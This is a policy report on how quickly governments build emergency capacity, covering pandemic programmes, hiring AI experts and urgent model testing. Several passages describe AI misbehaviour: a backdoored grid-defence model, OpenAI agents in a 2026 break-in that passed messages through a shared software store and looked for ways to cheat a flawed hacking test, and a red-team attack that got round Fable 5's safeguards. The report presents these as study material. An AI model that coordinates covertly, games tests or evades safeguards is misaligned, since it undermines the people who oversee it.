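- They assigned jobs by skill, whether a person worked for the government or a contractor.
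- They bought monitoring tools and hired separate teams to build replacements for the account system and two other main components.

Most of the extra staff arrived within three weeks of the launch, and the site was working for most users by 1 December. It was available 42 per cent of the time in early November and more than 90 per cent by the end of the month, according to the agency's own figures. It could handle more than 35,000 users at once, fewer than the roughly 50,000 implied by the original plan, and put people in an online queue when it was full. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan by 28 December.

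The contracts, the code and the people who had written it were in place beforehand, but the government had to improvise the leadership, the outside team and the monitoring. One CMS official said the agency had needed "an organizational surge" more than a technological one. The failed additions in September support that view, but the new managers, outside engineers and extra computing capacity all arrived within weeks of one another, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

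Accenture replaced CGI Federal too late to explain the recovery. CMS awarded the contract without full and open competition, using a "letter contract" to speed up the process. Accenture presented its proposal in December and started in January by shadowing CGI Federal's staff. A few days before Accenture arrived, CGI Federal's managers learned from the *Washington Post* that they were losing the work, though both companies later said the handover went smoothly.

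The team met its December date partly by leaving out some functions. CMS postponed the site for small businesses by a year, and in February 2014 the system still couldn't resolve about 2.6 million of the 2.9 million cases in which an applicant's details did not match government records. Staff worked 24-hour shifts and slept in nearby hotels, and some later left or moved to other programmes because of the strain. The estimated value of the six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million by early 2014. Part of the increase came from new requirements, but CGI Federal's contract also required the government to pay for the hours the company spent correcting defects.

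## Which institutional features produced the speed, and what do the failures show?

The Manhattan Project, Operation Warp Speed and the RECOVERY trial all reached their goals, but their shared features prove little if failed programmes had them too. Four COVID-19 efforts went at least partly wrong: Britain's attempt to design new ventilators, England's Nightingale hospitals, a vaccine plant in Baltimore, and the British government's priority lane for buying protective equipment. The people running them also paid early, tolerated waste and cut procedure.

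### The Ventilator Challenge

In early March 2020, planners at NHS England thought hospitals might need up to 90,000 beds with ventilators in a reasonable worst case. Hospitals could find about 7,400 ventilators. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020) gives these figures and describes two programmes that ran in parallel. The health department bought ventilators, mostly from abroad, and the Cabinet Office ran a "Ventilator Challenge" to get more made in the UK.

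Before it knew which designs would work, the Cabinet Office chose 17 participants from more than 5,000 offers and sought contracts with them as if they had already won, paying their reasonable costs and covering some of their legal risks. A panel of doctors, regulators and officials met 12 times in nine weeks and removed designs along the way.

All four ventilator designs that the Cabinet Office ordered were based on existing machines. The biggest order, for £116 million, was for about 11,700 units of an anaesthesia machine from the small firm Penlon. Ford, Airbus and other manufacturers helped Penlon build it in quantity. Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026), on government purchasing for the Covid-19 inquiry, dates that contract to 26 March, 13 days after the challenge began. By July the challenge had produced over 15,000 ventilators, roughly four and a half years' output at the normal rate.

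No wholly new design won an order. Dyson, which makes household appliances, had engineers, a supply chain and encouragement from ministers, but the assessors found its machine less clinically viable than others. The Cabinet Office believed that five other new products could have met the standard with more time, but by May and June it no longer needed them and stopped paying for the work. The episode shows that adapted designs were faster, but not whether the new ones would have worked.

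The specification also kept changing. The first version, on 14 March, specified a very basic machine, and the fourth, on 10 April, put more weight on sophisticated features because doctors had learned more about the disease. A firm with a working medical device could probably adapt to such changes more easily than a team starting from nothing. Derek Hill, a professor who advised some of the teams, told the Science Media Centre (2020) that scaling up existing designs had worked better than having talented people with no experience of ventilators create new ones.

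Even the adapted machines arrived too late for the emergency. When admissions peaked in mid-April, the challenge had delivered about 200 ventilators, and English hospitals had 2,938 empty ventilator beds. By mid-September the government had sent only about 2,150 of the machines from both programmes to hospitals and kept the rest in reserve. The Cabinet Office expected to lose £113 million on designs, parts and factory capacity it never used, and Hallett puts the eventual write-off at £143.1 million. Using the earlier figure, ventilators from the challenge cost an average of £18,300 each, including all the abandoned designs, against £22,300 for those the health department bought. The machines differed too much for an exact comparison, but the abandoned designs clearly did not make the programme ruinously expensive.

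### The Nightingale hospitals

In late March 2020 the NHS turned a London convention centre into a critical care unit in nine days. *Rapid establishment of a COVID-19 critical care unit in a convention centre* (Proudfoot, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021) gives the clinicians' account. The unit opened with one nurse for every six patients and one consultant for every 30. It treated 54 patients between 7 April and 7 May, and never more than 35 at once. About 48 per cent of its patients died in critical care, almost the same as the national rate for comparable patients, which is creditable for a site that began without an oxygen supply. But doctors may have sent the unit their more stable patients, and half of the unit's patients later moved elsewhere.

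The largest Nightingale hospitals reportedly had plans for 4,000 beds, which would have needed 16,000 staff, according to The King's Fund (2021), a health policy think tank. The health service already had 100,000 vacancies when the pandemic began. Pritchard (2024), then chief executive of NHS England, told the inquiry that the service could buy more beds but could not use them without clinical staff, and could not fully train new staff quickly.

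The programme cost £358 million. Dunton (2024), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports that the sites in Birmingham, Harrogate, Bristol and Sunderland never admitted a COVID-19 patient, while London took 57, Manchester 84 and Exeter 247. That comes to more than £900,000 per COVID-19 patient, although some sites also provided scans, vaccinations or other care.

Pritchard defended the decision by saying that officials expected to need the hospitals and had data only on patients already in hospital. "The alternative is that you do not treat people at all," she said. That is a fair defence of building something in March, but not of planning thousands of beds, because staff would have been just as scarce if the patients had come. The King's Fund points out that managers could have stretched staffing further, but this would have meant poor care on a mass scale. In Birmingham the existing hospitals expanded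 instead, which Pritchard called a "much better" model.

In July 2020 the Treasury and the prime minister's office refused a request for 10,000 permanent beds, partly because they wanted the health service to make more use of the empty Nightingale hospitals.

### The Baltimore vaccine plant

From 2012, the US government helped pay for Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore so that it could make vaccines in a pandemic. The plant was the kind of surge capacity that planners recommend, and officials turned to it for vaccines in 2020. By August 2022, inspectors and the company had rejected 525 million doses made there, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022). That is more than Operation Warp Speed's original goal of 300 million doses for the whole country.

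About 240 million of the doses dated from late 2020 and early 2021, and the cross-contamination came to light in March 2021. Another 135 million were made between August 2021 and February 2022, so the plant still had serious quality problems months after they came to light. AP's *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker* reports that Emergent received $330 million of public money before the government ended the contract, and that senior executives had heard warnings about its quality systems for years. The government gave Emergent the work despite that history, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022). Both committees had Democratic chairs and were investigating a Trump administration contract, so their account of who was to blame calls for some caution, though the count of rejected doses is less open to dispute.

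### The priority lane for protective equipment

Britain had too few masks, gowns and gloves in stock when the pandemic began. On 23 March, Cabinet Office officials warned against appealing publicly for suppliers without a system for sorting the replies. The health secretary issued the appeal anyway on 10 April. Officials received about 25,000 offers from 15,000 suppliers in roughly 15 weeks. On one day in May, they were assessing 6,063 offers and had three about to become contracts.

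Since March, officials had also run a High Priority Lane, mainly for offers referred by ministers, members of parliament and other senior people. Suppliers in the lane got a dedicated caseworker, and officials tried to contact them within 24 hours. Nearly two-thirds of the people who referred successful offers had not checked the supplier themselves.

| | Priority lane | Other offers |
|---|---|---|
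| Suppliers making offers | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers winning contracts | 54 (13%) | 160 (1%) |
| Contracts placed directly with a manufacturer | 11% | 28% |

Hallett also found that contracts from the lane cost more per item on average and more often had performance problems. The data have gaps, and part of the price difference probably reflects earlier purchases in a worse market. She found favourable treatment but no corruption in the final decisions to award contracts. The High Court ruled in January 2022 that the lane breached the duty to treat bidders equally, although the judge thought the same companies would probably have won anyway (Local Government Lawyer, *Use of VIP lanes in government PPE procurement unlawful, High Court finds*, 2022).

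The British governments spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Contracts from the lane came to £4.2 billion, so more than half of the waste must have arisen outside it.

### Nine candidate features

The successes and failures suggest nine features that might explain speed:

- **Groundwork:** a design, technology or procedure that already worked before the emergency.
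- **Measurable goal:** a number, date or test that would show whether the programme had failed.
- **One leader with the money:** a single person who could decide and spend without asking several departments.
- **Payment before proof:** public money committed before anyone knew that the product worked.
- **Parallel routes:** several designs or suppliers pursuing the same result at once.
- **Legal powers ready:** powers that existed before the emergency and fitted it.
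- **Supplier ties:** working relationships with the companies or institutions that would do the job.
- **Reviewers alongside:** regulators or testers who worked with developers during development.
- **Tolerance of waste:** acceptance from the start that some spending would produce nothing.

The table grades 15 cases on each feature. A dash means the feature did not arise or the evidence is too thin to grade.

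| Case | Groundwork | Goal | Leader | Early payment | Parallel routes | Legal powers | Supplier ties | Reviewers | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | | | | | | | | | |
| Liberty ships | yes | yes | part | yes | no | – | – | – | yes |
| Manhattan Project | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| MRAP vehicles, from 2007 | yes | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
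| Wilhelmshaven terminal | yes | yes | – | – | yes | no | – | no | yes |
| Operation Warp Speed | yes | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | yes | part | yes |
| UK Vaccine Taskforce | yes | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | part | – | yes |
| South Korean testing | yes | yes | – | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| RECOVERY trial | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| HealthCare.gov repair | yes | yes | part | – | part | – | yes | – | – |
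| Adapted ventilators | yes | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | yes |
| **Failed or late** | | | | | | | | | |
| New ventilator designs | no | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Nightingale hospitals | no | part | – | yes | no | – | no | – | yes |
| Baltimore vaccine plant | part | yes | – | yes | no | – | yes | – | yes |
| Priority lane | no | part | no | yes | yes | part | no | no | yes |
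| US testing, February 2020 | part | no | no | – | no | part | no | no | – |

### What separates the fast cases from the failures

Groundwork best separates the fast cases from the failures. Nine of the ten fast cases had it in full, and none of the five failures did. The exception, the Manhattan Project, took almost three years under Groves. The two ventilator rows come closest to a controlled comparison, because both kinds of design went through the same office in the same weeks, with the same funding, panel and regulator. The rows differ only in the columns for groundwork and supplier ties.

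In some of the failures, preparations existed but nobody had tested them. The CDC had long experience with infectious disease, but the laboratory that made its faulty test kit had no procedures for making test kits. Officials counted the Baltimore plant as ready despite the warnings. South Korea's emergency approval procedure took about 60 days on its first real use, for Zika, and ten days for COVID-19. A country first using that procedure in 2020 might well have needed the 60 days.

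Four of the five failures involved payment before proof and tolerance of waste, so neither feature predicts success. Pfizer received no federal development money for its vaccine, the first authorised in the United States, but it did have a guaranteed buyer. The kind of waste mattered more than the amount. In the Ventilator Challenge, officials knew that most designs would fail, dropped them one at a time and recovered about £36 million by reselling parts. Buyers of protective equipment, however, lacked reliable figures for what hospitals held or used, so they couldn't tell when to stop buying.

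Parallel routes help only if they can fail for different reasons. Seven Nightingale sites all depended on the same scarce nurses. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that enough staff existed and, if they did, each site had an independent 50 per cent chance of succeeding (both figures are invented). The chance that at least one of *n* sites succeeds is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), which is 15 per cent for one site, just under 30 per cent for seven, and never more than 30 per cent however many sites are added. American testing in February 2020 had only one route, a single kit from one agency, and no plan for its failure.

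South Korea and the United States had their first cases on the same day and approved their first tests on the same day. But South Korea had several advantages at once, including willing companies, accredited laboratories, a smaller population and the memory of MERS, so comparing the two countries' testing cannot show which advantage mattered most. The comparison does show that an emergency power can slow a response it was not designed for, as the American declaration slowed hospital laboratories' own tests.

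Waivers can also push work to a later stage where there are fewer people to do it. In Britain, relaxed rules at first cut the average approval time for masks from about 12 weeks to two. But buyers then had to deal with forged safety certificates, and by 9 April about 4.5 million items were waiting for inspection at the main warehouse. By July the wait to get a surgical gown tested was between three months and a year.

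The ventilator regulators handled the same pressure better. Approval normally takes 18 to 24 months, but the medicines regulator set up a dedicated team on 13 March and gave engineers feedback while they were still designing and testing. It did not lower its standards, as Dyson's experience showed. MRAP testers and South Korea's disease agency had also worked alongside manufacturers. Even with the regulator's feedback, the new ventilators weren't ready in time, so early review reduces waiting but can't replace a working design.

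The evidence that a single leader speeds up a programme is mixed. General Groves is the only clear example in the table. Kate Bingham still needed ministers to approve the UK Vaccine Taskforce's largest purchases, and South Korea and RECOVERY did well without a single leader. Stronger support comes from programmes that changed partway through. The Marine Corps took 21 months to sign its first MRAP contract. Once the Navy's acquisition chief had approved a rapid programme, it had the first units ready in eight months. Extra computing capacity did not help HealthCare.gov in September 2013, and the site recovered only after new managers arrived.

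The teams buying protective equipment lacked that authority. Separate teams passed each offer through eight steps in sequence. Two finance officials had to approve almost everything under £100 million, sometimes as many as 11 offers a day. The Treasury and the health department disagreed about risk throughout, and in the winter of 2020–21 the Treasury refused retrospective approval for £13 billion of the spending. For ventilators, by contrast, it had given the Cabinet Office authority to spend more than £400 million with very light controls.

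All ten fast cases had a measurable goal, but so did some of the failures. The choice of unit also matters. The Nightingale planners counted beds and produced them, but a target in staffed beds would have exposed the staff shortage before construction started.

Supplier ties saved time mainly by reducing the number of bad offers. On 16 March 2020 the prime minister spoke to about 60 chosen manufacturers about ventilators, and the government appealed to the public the same day. The appeal brought about 700 offers within days, of which 40 deserved a follow-up. Sir Gareth Rhys Williams, then the government's chief commercial officer, said answering them all "nearly broke the back of the team". He suspected that the open call for protective equipment had yielded little compared with bringing an industry's firms together. Ties would also have helped with contracts. The firms working with Smiths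 Medical, which made one of the adapted ventilators, hesitated while Smiths negotiated liability for faults, and Hallett recommends settling such terms before the next emergency.

### Research on crisis innovation

The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat argue in *The World War II crisis innovation model* (2023) that people who call for a new Manhattan Project to solve a problem quickly often overlook the larger effort around the original. President Roosevelt created the US Office of Scientific Research and Development in June 1941, six months before the country entered the war. It signed more than 2,000 research contracts, worth about $7.4 billion in today's money, and launched dozens of programmes besides the early atomic work.

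The office chose its priorities with the military, which would use the results, and paid mostly for applied research. Its head, Vannevar Bush, often let companies keep the patents on what they invented, with a free licence for military use, because he needed their cooperation. His staff also steered the laboratories. In the malaria programme, they divided thousands of compounds among the teams to avoid duplicated work and gaps. A government facing an AI emergency would probably need this kind of coordination more than a single large plant, because much of the relevant knowledge is spread across companies and research groups that it does not control.

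In an earlier version of the paper, Gross and Sampat (2020) concluded that several parts of this model still apply, especially in crises. They cautioned against generalising from the war, partly because the United States had a much less developed research system in 1941 than in 2020. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) compares the two efforts and sets out four choices that any crisis programme faces.

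One choice is whether officials set priorities from above or let researchers propose them. For ventilators, a senior doctor and her husband, an engineer, wrote the first specification in one working day because there was no time to consult. South Korea's disease agency instead published a reference method and let companies bring their own kits. Another choice is whether to concentrate money on a few recipients or spread it. The CDC's single kit is near one end of that range, and Warp Speed's six vaccines are near the other.

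The third choice is how to handle patents. The Cabinet Office protected ventilator makers against claims that they had inadvertently copied someone else's invention. The last choice concerns the work that a crisis programme displaces. The Nightingales are the clearest example, since fully staffing them would have meant taking nurses and doctors from hospitals that were already short of staff.

### Limits of the comparison

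Fifteen cases are too few to establish how important each of the nine features is. Nine yes-or-no features can combine in 512 ways, and in these cases they mostly occur together, since a government willing to pay before proof has usually accepted waste as well. Ten of the 15 cases come from a single pandemic. The grades were also easier to give because the outcomes were known. The Baltimore plant gets "part" for groundwork, but an official grading it in 2019 might well have written "yes".

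The choice of cases is another source of bias. Successful crash programmes attract historians, and *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) notes how often scientists and policymakers invoked the Manhattan Project early in the pandemic. The failures in the table are the ones that auditors, courts or inquiries examined, so programmes that officials abandoned quietly are missing. Luck also affects whether a programme is classed as a success or a failure. If demand for intensive care had come close to the worst-case forecast, people would remember Britain's 15,000 ventilators differently, and perhaps the Nightingales as well.

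Few accounts include all the waste and harm. Pritchard says expanding emergency care held back routine treatment and is one reason for the health service's record waiting lists. No budget for the Nightingales includes that harm. Hallett published the total for wasted protective equipment six years after the purchases. Accounts also leave out some benefits. In *America, Jump-started* (2020), Gross and Sampat found that wartime research contracts set off clusters of technology companies across the United States, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s.

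Most people also shared the goal in the 15 emergencies. Everyone involved wanted the ships, the vaccines and the working website, and suppliers had contracts to gain. The nearest thing to organised opposition came from the environmental groups at Wilhelmshaven, who lost. No government in these cases had to take a popular product away from a company that denied it was dangerous, whereas the Commerce Department did this with Fable 5 in June 2026.

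## How quickly could a government bring in AI experts?

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5, the people who knew the model best worked for Anthropic, which objected to the order. A government in that position needs its own specialists. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 paper by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, concluded that the United States could not bring in outside specialists fast enough, because even its quicker hiring methods routinely take three to six months.

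The researchers first asked AI security specialists which crises would need the federal government, and kept seven that seemed plausible within two to five years. They then interviewed current and former officials and outside experts about who could respond, and compared the legal routes for hiring on six questions, such as who pays and what work the recruits may do. They considered only US citizens, because foreigners can't get a security clearance. They couldn't count the experts, since nobody in government keeps a complete list and companies are reluctant to disclose theirs, so the study is much stronger on the hiring rules than on the number of experts available.

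### Who would be needed, and where they work

In one of the seven scenarios, American power grid operators suspect that a foreign state has planted a backdoor in the AI system that defends their networks. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. The operators can't simply turn the system off, because the older tools it replaced would miss more attacks. The government needs people who can search the model for the backdoor, trace where it came from and design a way for humans to override it. O’Brien and colleagues sort the skills for such crises into eight kinds:

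- **Foundational research and safety engineering:** understanding and controlling how models behave.
- **Model evaluation and red-teaming:** finding out what a model can do and how it fails.
- **Multi-agent safety:** working out what happens when several AI systems interact.
- **Engineering and hardware:** monitoring the chips a model runs on, and rolling it back or shutting it down.
- **Adversarial defence:** protecting model weights and removing backdoors.
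- **Application security:** blocking jailbreaks and other misuse by a model's users.
- **Data forensics:** tracing contaminated training data.
- **Risk governance:** checking a model's security controls against official standards.

The power grid scenario calls for six of the eight areas of expertise. The theft of weights from a model that is good at biological design calls for only two, evaluation and adversarial defence. An appendix to the study also lists security engineering, which covers data centres and the storage of weights, so the number eight is a little arbitrary.

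Most people with these skills work outside government. The leading AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, and their staff have nearly all of the skills listed. CAISI had slightly more than 20 people in 2025. The Energy Department's national laboratories, the Pentagon's research agencies and the National Security Agency have more, but outsiders can't tell how many. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 AI specialists in 2024, some of whom have since left.

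O'Brien and colleagues think the easiest outsiders to reach are at government-funded research centres, such as MITRE and RAND, because more of their staff are citizens with clearances. But these centres don't have enough of the right people. Universities have deep knowledge in narrow areas but less experience of working under pressure. The citizenship requirement also excludes many experts. In 2022, non-citizens earned 59 per cent of AI-related doctorates from American universities.

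### Three ways to hire

Federal agencies normally advertise a job and rank the applicants. O'Brien and colleagues favour three routes that skip this competition: borrowing staff from another employer under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, appointing people temporarily as experts or consultants, and hiring under Schedule A, which lists job categories that the government's personnel office has exempted from the usual procedure.

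| | Loan from another employer | Expert or consultant | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can come** | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Anyone, including company employees | Mostly anyone, depending on the category |
| **Who pays** | Government and employer, in whatever shares they agree | Government, up to about $163,000 a year, unless the expert waives pay | Government, on its normal pay scale |
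| **Main obstacle** | Excludes for-profit companies; needs a legal agreement for each loan | Recruits may not do work that regular staff do | Tight time limits in the category that best fits a crisis |
| **Time to hire** | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Uncertain; internal reviews can cause delay | Usually weeks or months |

A loan of staff would suit a research group such as METR or Redwood Research, but not Anthropic or Google. The lender can also end the loan at any time, and is most likely to do so in a crisis, when it needs its own experts.

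Under the rule on consultants, CAISSI's lawyers might refuse to let it hire a consultant to test models, because its staff already do that work. Yet the agency would want more testers in an emergency. The regulations also forbid using consultants to cover staff shortages.

US federal agencies can use a hiring authority called Schedule A to fill any "critical hiring need". O'Brien and colleagues think an agency could conceivably do this within days or a couple of weeks. These appointments last up to 30 days and can be renewed once. The Office of Personnel Management could create a longer-lasting category for AI emergencies without asking Congress.

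The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that advises on federal hiring, estimates that borrowing staff from another employer takes three to six months, and that Schedule A hiring probably takes about as long. There is no average for consultants, and none of these figures comes from an emergency. A determined government could probably move faster. HealthCare.gov got most of its extra staff within three weeks of its failed launch, although they didn't need access to secret intelligence.

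Hiring at the normal pace would have been far too slow for the incidents of 2026. If an agency had started recruiting on 12 June, the day of the order against Fable 5, its new staff would have arrived between mid-September and mid-December, more than two months after the model went back on sale on 1 July.

### Clearances, shares and reluctant employers

A Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, colleagues and neighbours. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict what its holders can see so tightly that it is of little use. Illegal drug use in the year before an application often rules a candidate out, and that includes marijuana, even in states that allow it. Past drug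 use may deter a good number of researchers in Silicon Valley from applying.

Shares are a harder problem. Federal criminal law forbids government employees to work on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, and AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. After the July break-in, this rule would probably, and rightly, have kept OpenAI employees who held shares in the company out of a government investigation of it. The rule might also have excluded employees of OpenAI's rivals, if the outcome could move the value of their shares.

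Experts can remove the conflict of interest by selling their shares, but few people would do that for a few weeks' service. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the UK AI Security Institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 it could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right.

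American law offers a partial remedy by letting agencies designate people as special government employees, who serve no more than 130 days in a year and can keep drawing an outside salary. They are still subject to the criminal rule on financial interests, and they are permanently banned from representing anyone before the government on a matter involving specific parties if they worked on it substantially while in government. MIT's lawyers tell its staff that a matter they handled in government will be off limits when they return. That advice may be too cautious, but it would deter a researcher whose career is in that field.

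Government hiring offices are often short-staffed and may not be able to judge AI researchers' skills, as some researchers have only a bachelor's degree. New recruits then wait a few weeks for building passes, computers and accounts. Agencies that recruit separately may compete for the same people.

Employers may be reluctant to lend their AI experts. A university is unlikely to let a large share of its AI staff leave at once, and a company may need its best people to deal with the same crisis. But a company whose own model caused the emergency would have a strong interest in joining the response, because doing so could limit the damage to its reputation. Its staff would be the easiest to borrow, but the government could rely on them least for an independent view.

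Contracts avoid some of these obstacles. The rules on personal shareholdings apply much less strictly to a contractor's employees, and an agency facing "unusual and compelling urgency" can skip full competition. If an umbrella contract already exists, the agency can place an order under it in a few weeks, or two months at most, according to people O'Brien and colleagues interviewed. Setting up a new umbrella contract generally takes several months or more. Contracting reduces the agency's need for its own experts, but it still needs staff who can judge the contractor's work.

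### A reserve corps

O'Brien and colleagues make six recommendations:

- Each agency should list the AI security expertise it already has.
- The government should create a national AI reserve corps.
- Agencies should write emergency clauses into contracts, and keep experts on retainers that pay only for hours worked.
- Congress should create a hiring power for AI emergencies, or extend the loan scheme to companies.
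- Agencies should speed up clearances and agree on how to treat past drug use.
- Agencies should employ recruiters who understand the field.

They think the reserve corps is the only option that might be enough by itself. A permanent office would recruit reservists for their skills from companies, universities, research centres and non-profits. It would complete their clearances, paperwork and ethics checks before any emergency, and the reservists would keep their normal jobs. Perhaps twice a year they would practise with federal agencies, possibly alongside the big AI conferences that many of them already attend. Former officials had warned that civilian reserves tend to coordinate badly because the members don't know each other or who is in charge.

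In an emergency, agencies would ask the office for help. The office would consult White House bodies such as the National Security Council and call up reservists with the right skills. Reservists would serve as special government employees for up to 130 days a year. They would receive federal pay, or more if Congress allowed it, and the government would encourage employers to make up the difference between that and their usual salaries. The law would protect their jobs as it protects those of military reservists.

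O'Brien and colleagues leave open where in government the corps should sit. Placing it in the White House would attract recruits, but a new president could easily drop the programme. The Department of Homeland Security has emergency powers and experience with surge staff, but several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, understands the technology but has little experience with emergencies.

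The United States has had a talent reserve before, the pool of industry executives under the Defense Production Act. During the Cold War it had few members, uneven training and very little money. The government never activated it, and it has been defunct since the Cold War ended. In *China's Sputnik moment* (July 2026), Siskind asked whether an AI talent reserve under President Trump would succeed where an earlier one had stalled. A talent reserve would help in an AI emergency only if its members already had security clearances and training for one.

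Even in a well-run corps, a reservist who had passed every check in advance could have to stand aside because they owned shares in the company involved in the emergency. The office would need enough people with each skill, spread across enough employers, to manage without some of them.

### How Britain built a permanent team

Britain started building a permanent team in 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that year, and later recalled them saying that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. The government committed £100 million to what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in June appointed Ian Hogarth to run it.

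In the Taskforce's first progress report, in September 2023, Hogarth wrote that the department had employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. In less than 12 weeks he had recruited Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine-learning academic, as research director and signed up outside groups including ARC Evals, now called METR. In November, Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute to continue the work. It published its first test results on leading models in May 2024, 11 months after Hogarth's appointment. So even with money, political backing and no emergency, Britain took about three months to assemble a small expert team and most of a year to publish test results.

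The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, reports funding of £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, though The New York Times put its total staff at roughly 100 in May 2026. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models.

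### CAISSI in late 2026

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November. It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, that his replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned. The head of CAISSI's parent institute has since also served as CAISSI's acting director.

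Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI had recently become more closely connected to the White House, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to an office there. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. If the team is still about the size it was in 2025, those three officials make up more than a tenth of it.

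Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. CAISSI has already stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Others think being closer to the president could bring the team more influence and money. Both could happen. In an emergency, direct access to the White House could shorten the decision stage, but outsiders would have less reason to trust a finding they couldn't read.

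OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. In October, Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) carried a similar call for the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once.

### Permanent staff or a reserve

The speed of each source of experts depends mainly on how much of the work the government has done beforehand:

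| Source of experts | Time until they can start | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Hours | The UK institute opened its July investigation within an hour of noticing a problem |
| Reservists cleared in advance | Days | The design of the proposed corps, which nobody has tested |
| An order under an existing contract | Weeks to two months | Interviews by O'Brien and colleagues |
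| New recruits, no Top Secret clearance | Three to six months | Normal hiring times |
| New recruits needing a Top Secret clearance | Six months to over a year | Normal clearance times |

O'Brien and colleagues give three main arguments for relying on a surge. Hiring hundreds of permanent specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much, and federal pay limits probably rule it out anyway. People who work at the frontier have more current skills. A government can also call on different experts for different threats.

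By a rough calculation, a reserve would be far cheaper than a permanent team, even with the extra cost of a programme office and exercises. Employing 200 specialists permanently at the $163,000 limit for consultants would cost about $33 million a year in salaries, more than three times CAISSI's budget. Paying 200 reservists at the same rate for ten days of training a year would cost about $1.3 million, plus a one-time $1 million for clearances at $5,000 each.

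The claim about pay is weaker. Britain has more than 100 technical staff at salaries far below what AI companies offer, and some of them describe the job as a "tour of duty". A government that spent $22.7 billion on armoured vehicles could also afford $33 million. The argument about current skills is more convincing, because a specialist who left a leading company two years ago may not have worked on anything like the model causing the emergency.

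A reserve also needs permanent staff to recognise the emergency, decide which experts to call, give them access to the systems and judge their advice. Without that help, newcomers are slow to become useful, as happened at HealthCare.gov. If each permanent specialist could brief and supervise three reservists (an invented ratio), a team of 20 could take on 60 and a team of 100 could take on 300. On that reasoning, the United States would get more from its first reservists if it enlarged CAISSI and gave it a permanent director before recruiting them.

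## How quickly could a government evaluate a dangerous model?

The experts a government calls in have to test the model before they can give useful advice. In July 2026, two government institutes took at most a week to judge how well a new Chinese model could hack. An outside team took four weeks to reconstruct what OpenAI's models had done in the July break-in, and still couldn't explain how the models had come to behave that way.

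### What an urgent evaluation needs

Testers need access to the model without its safeguards to measure what it can do, and with them to see whether the safeguards work. If the model has already misbehaved, they also need the logs of what it did.

An agency can prepare much of an evaluation without knowing which model will cause the emergency:

| Need | What an agency can prepare | What it can do only in the emergency |
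|---|---|---|
| Access | Agreements with developers, accounts, building passes | Get this model without its safeguards, and its logs |
| Tests | Standard tests, with scores for earlier models | Write tests for an ability nobody expected |
| Secure place | Isolated computers and networks | Load the model and check that the isolation holds |
| People | Permanent staff and cleared reservists | Find specialists in the particular danger |
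| Standard | A threshold and an official who applies it | Judge a result close to the threshold |

By May 2026, the United States had improved its access to models for testing. That month Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated earlier agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The agreements also allow tests after a model is on the market, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). All five agreements are voluntary, and they don't cover Meta or any Chinese developer. In July, CAISI's parent institute announced a platform that grades models on data only the institute holds, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation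 platform*.

A secure place to run the tests may be the hardest thing to improvise, because the July break-in began inside a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep its AI agents apart, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store and found they could leave messages there. The test, ExploitGym, was also flawed. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into by the required method, and agents that had unknowingly received such tasks looked for ways to cheat. An agency that rushed a test like this on a model it already suspected could cause a second emergency.

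### Measured times

CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders can't time most of its work. The evaluations below have dates:

| Evaluation, 2026 | Time taken | What it could establish | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's attack on Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours; two more days for harmful tasks with several steps | A way round the safeguards existed | How much this added to what other models offered |
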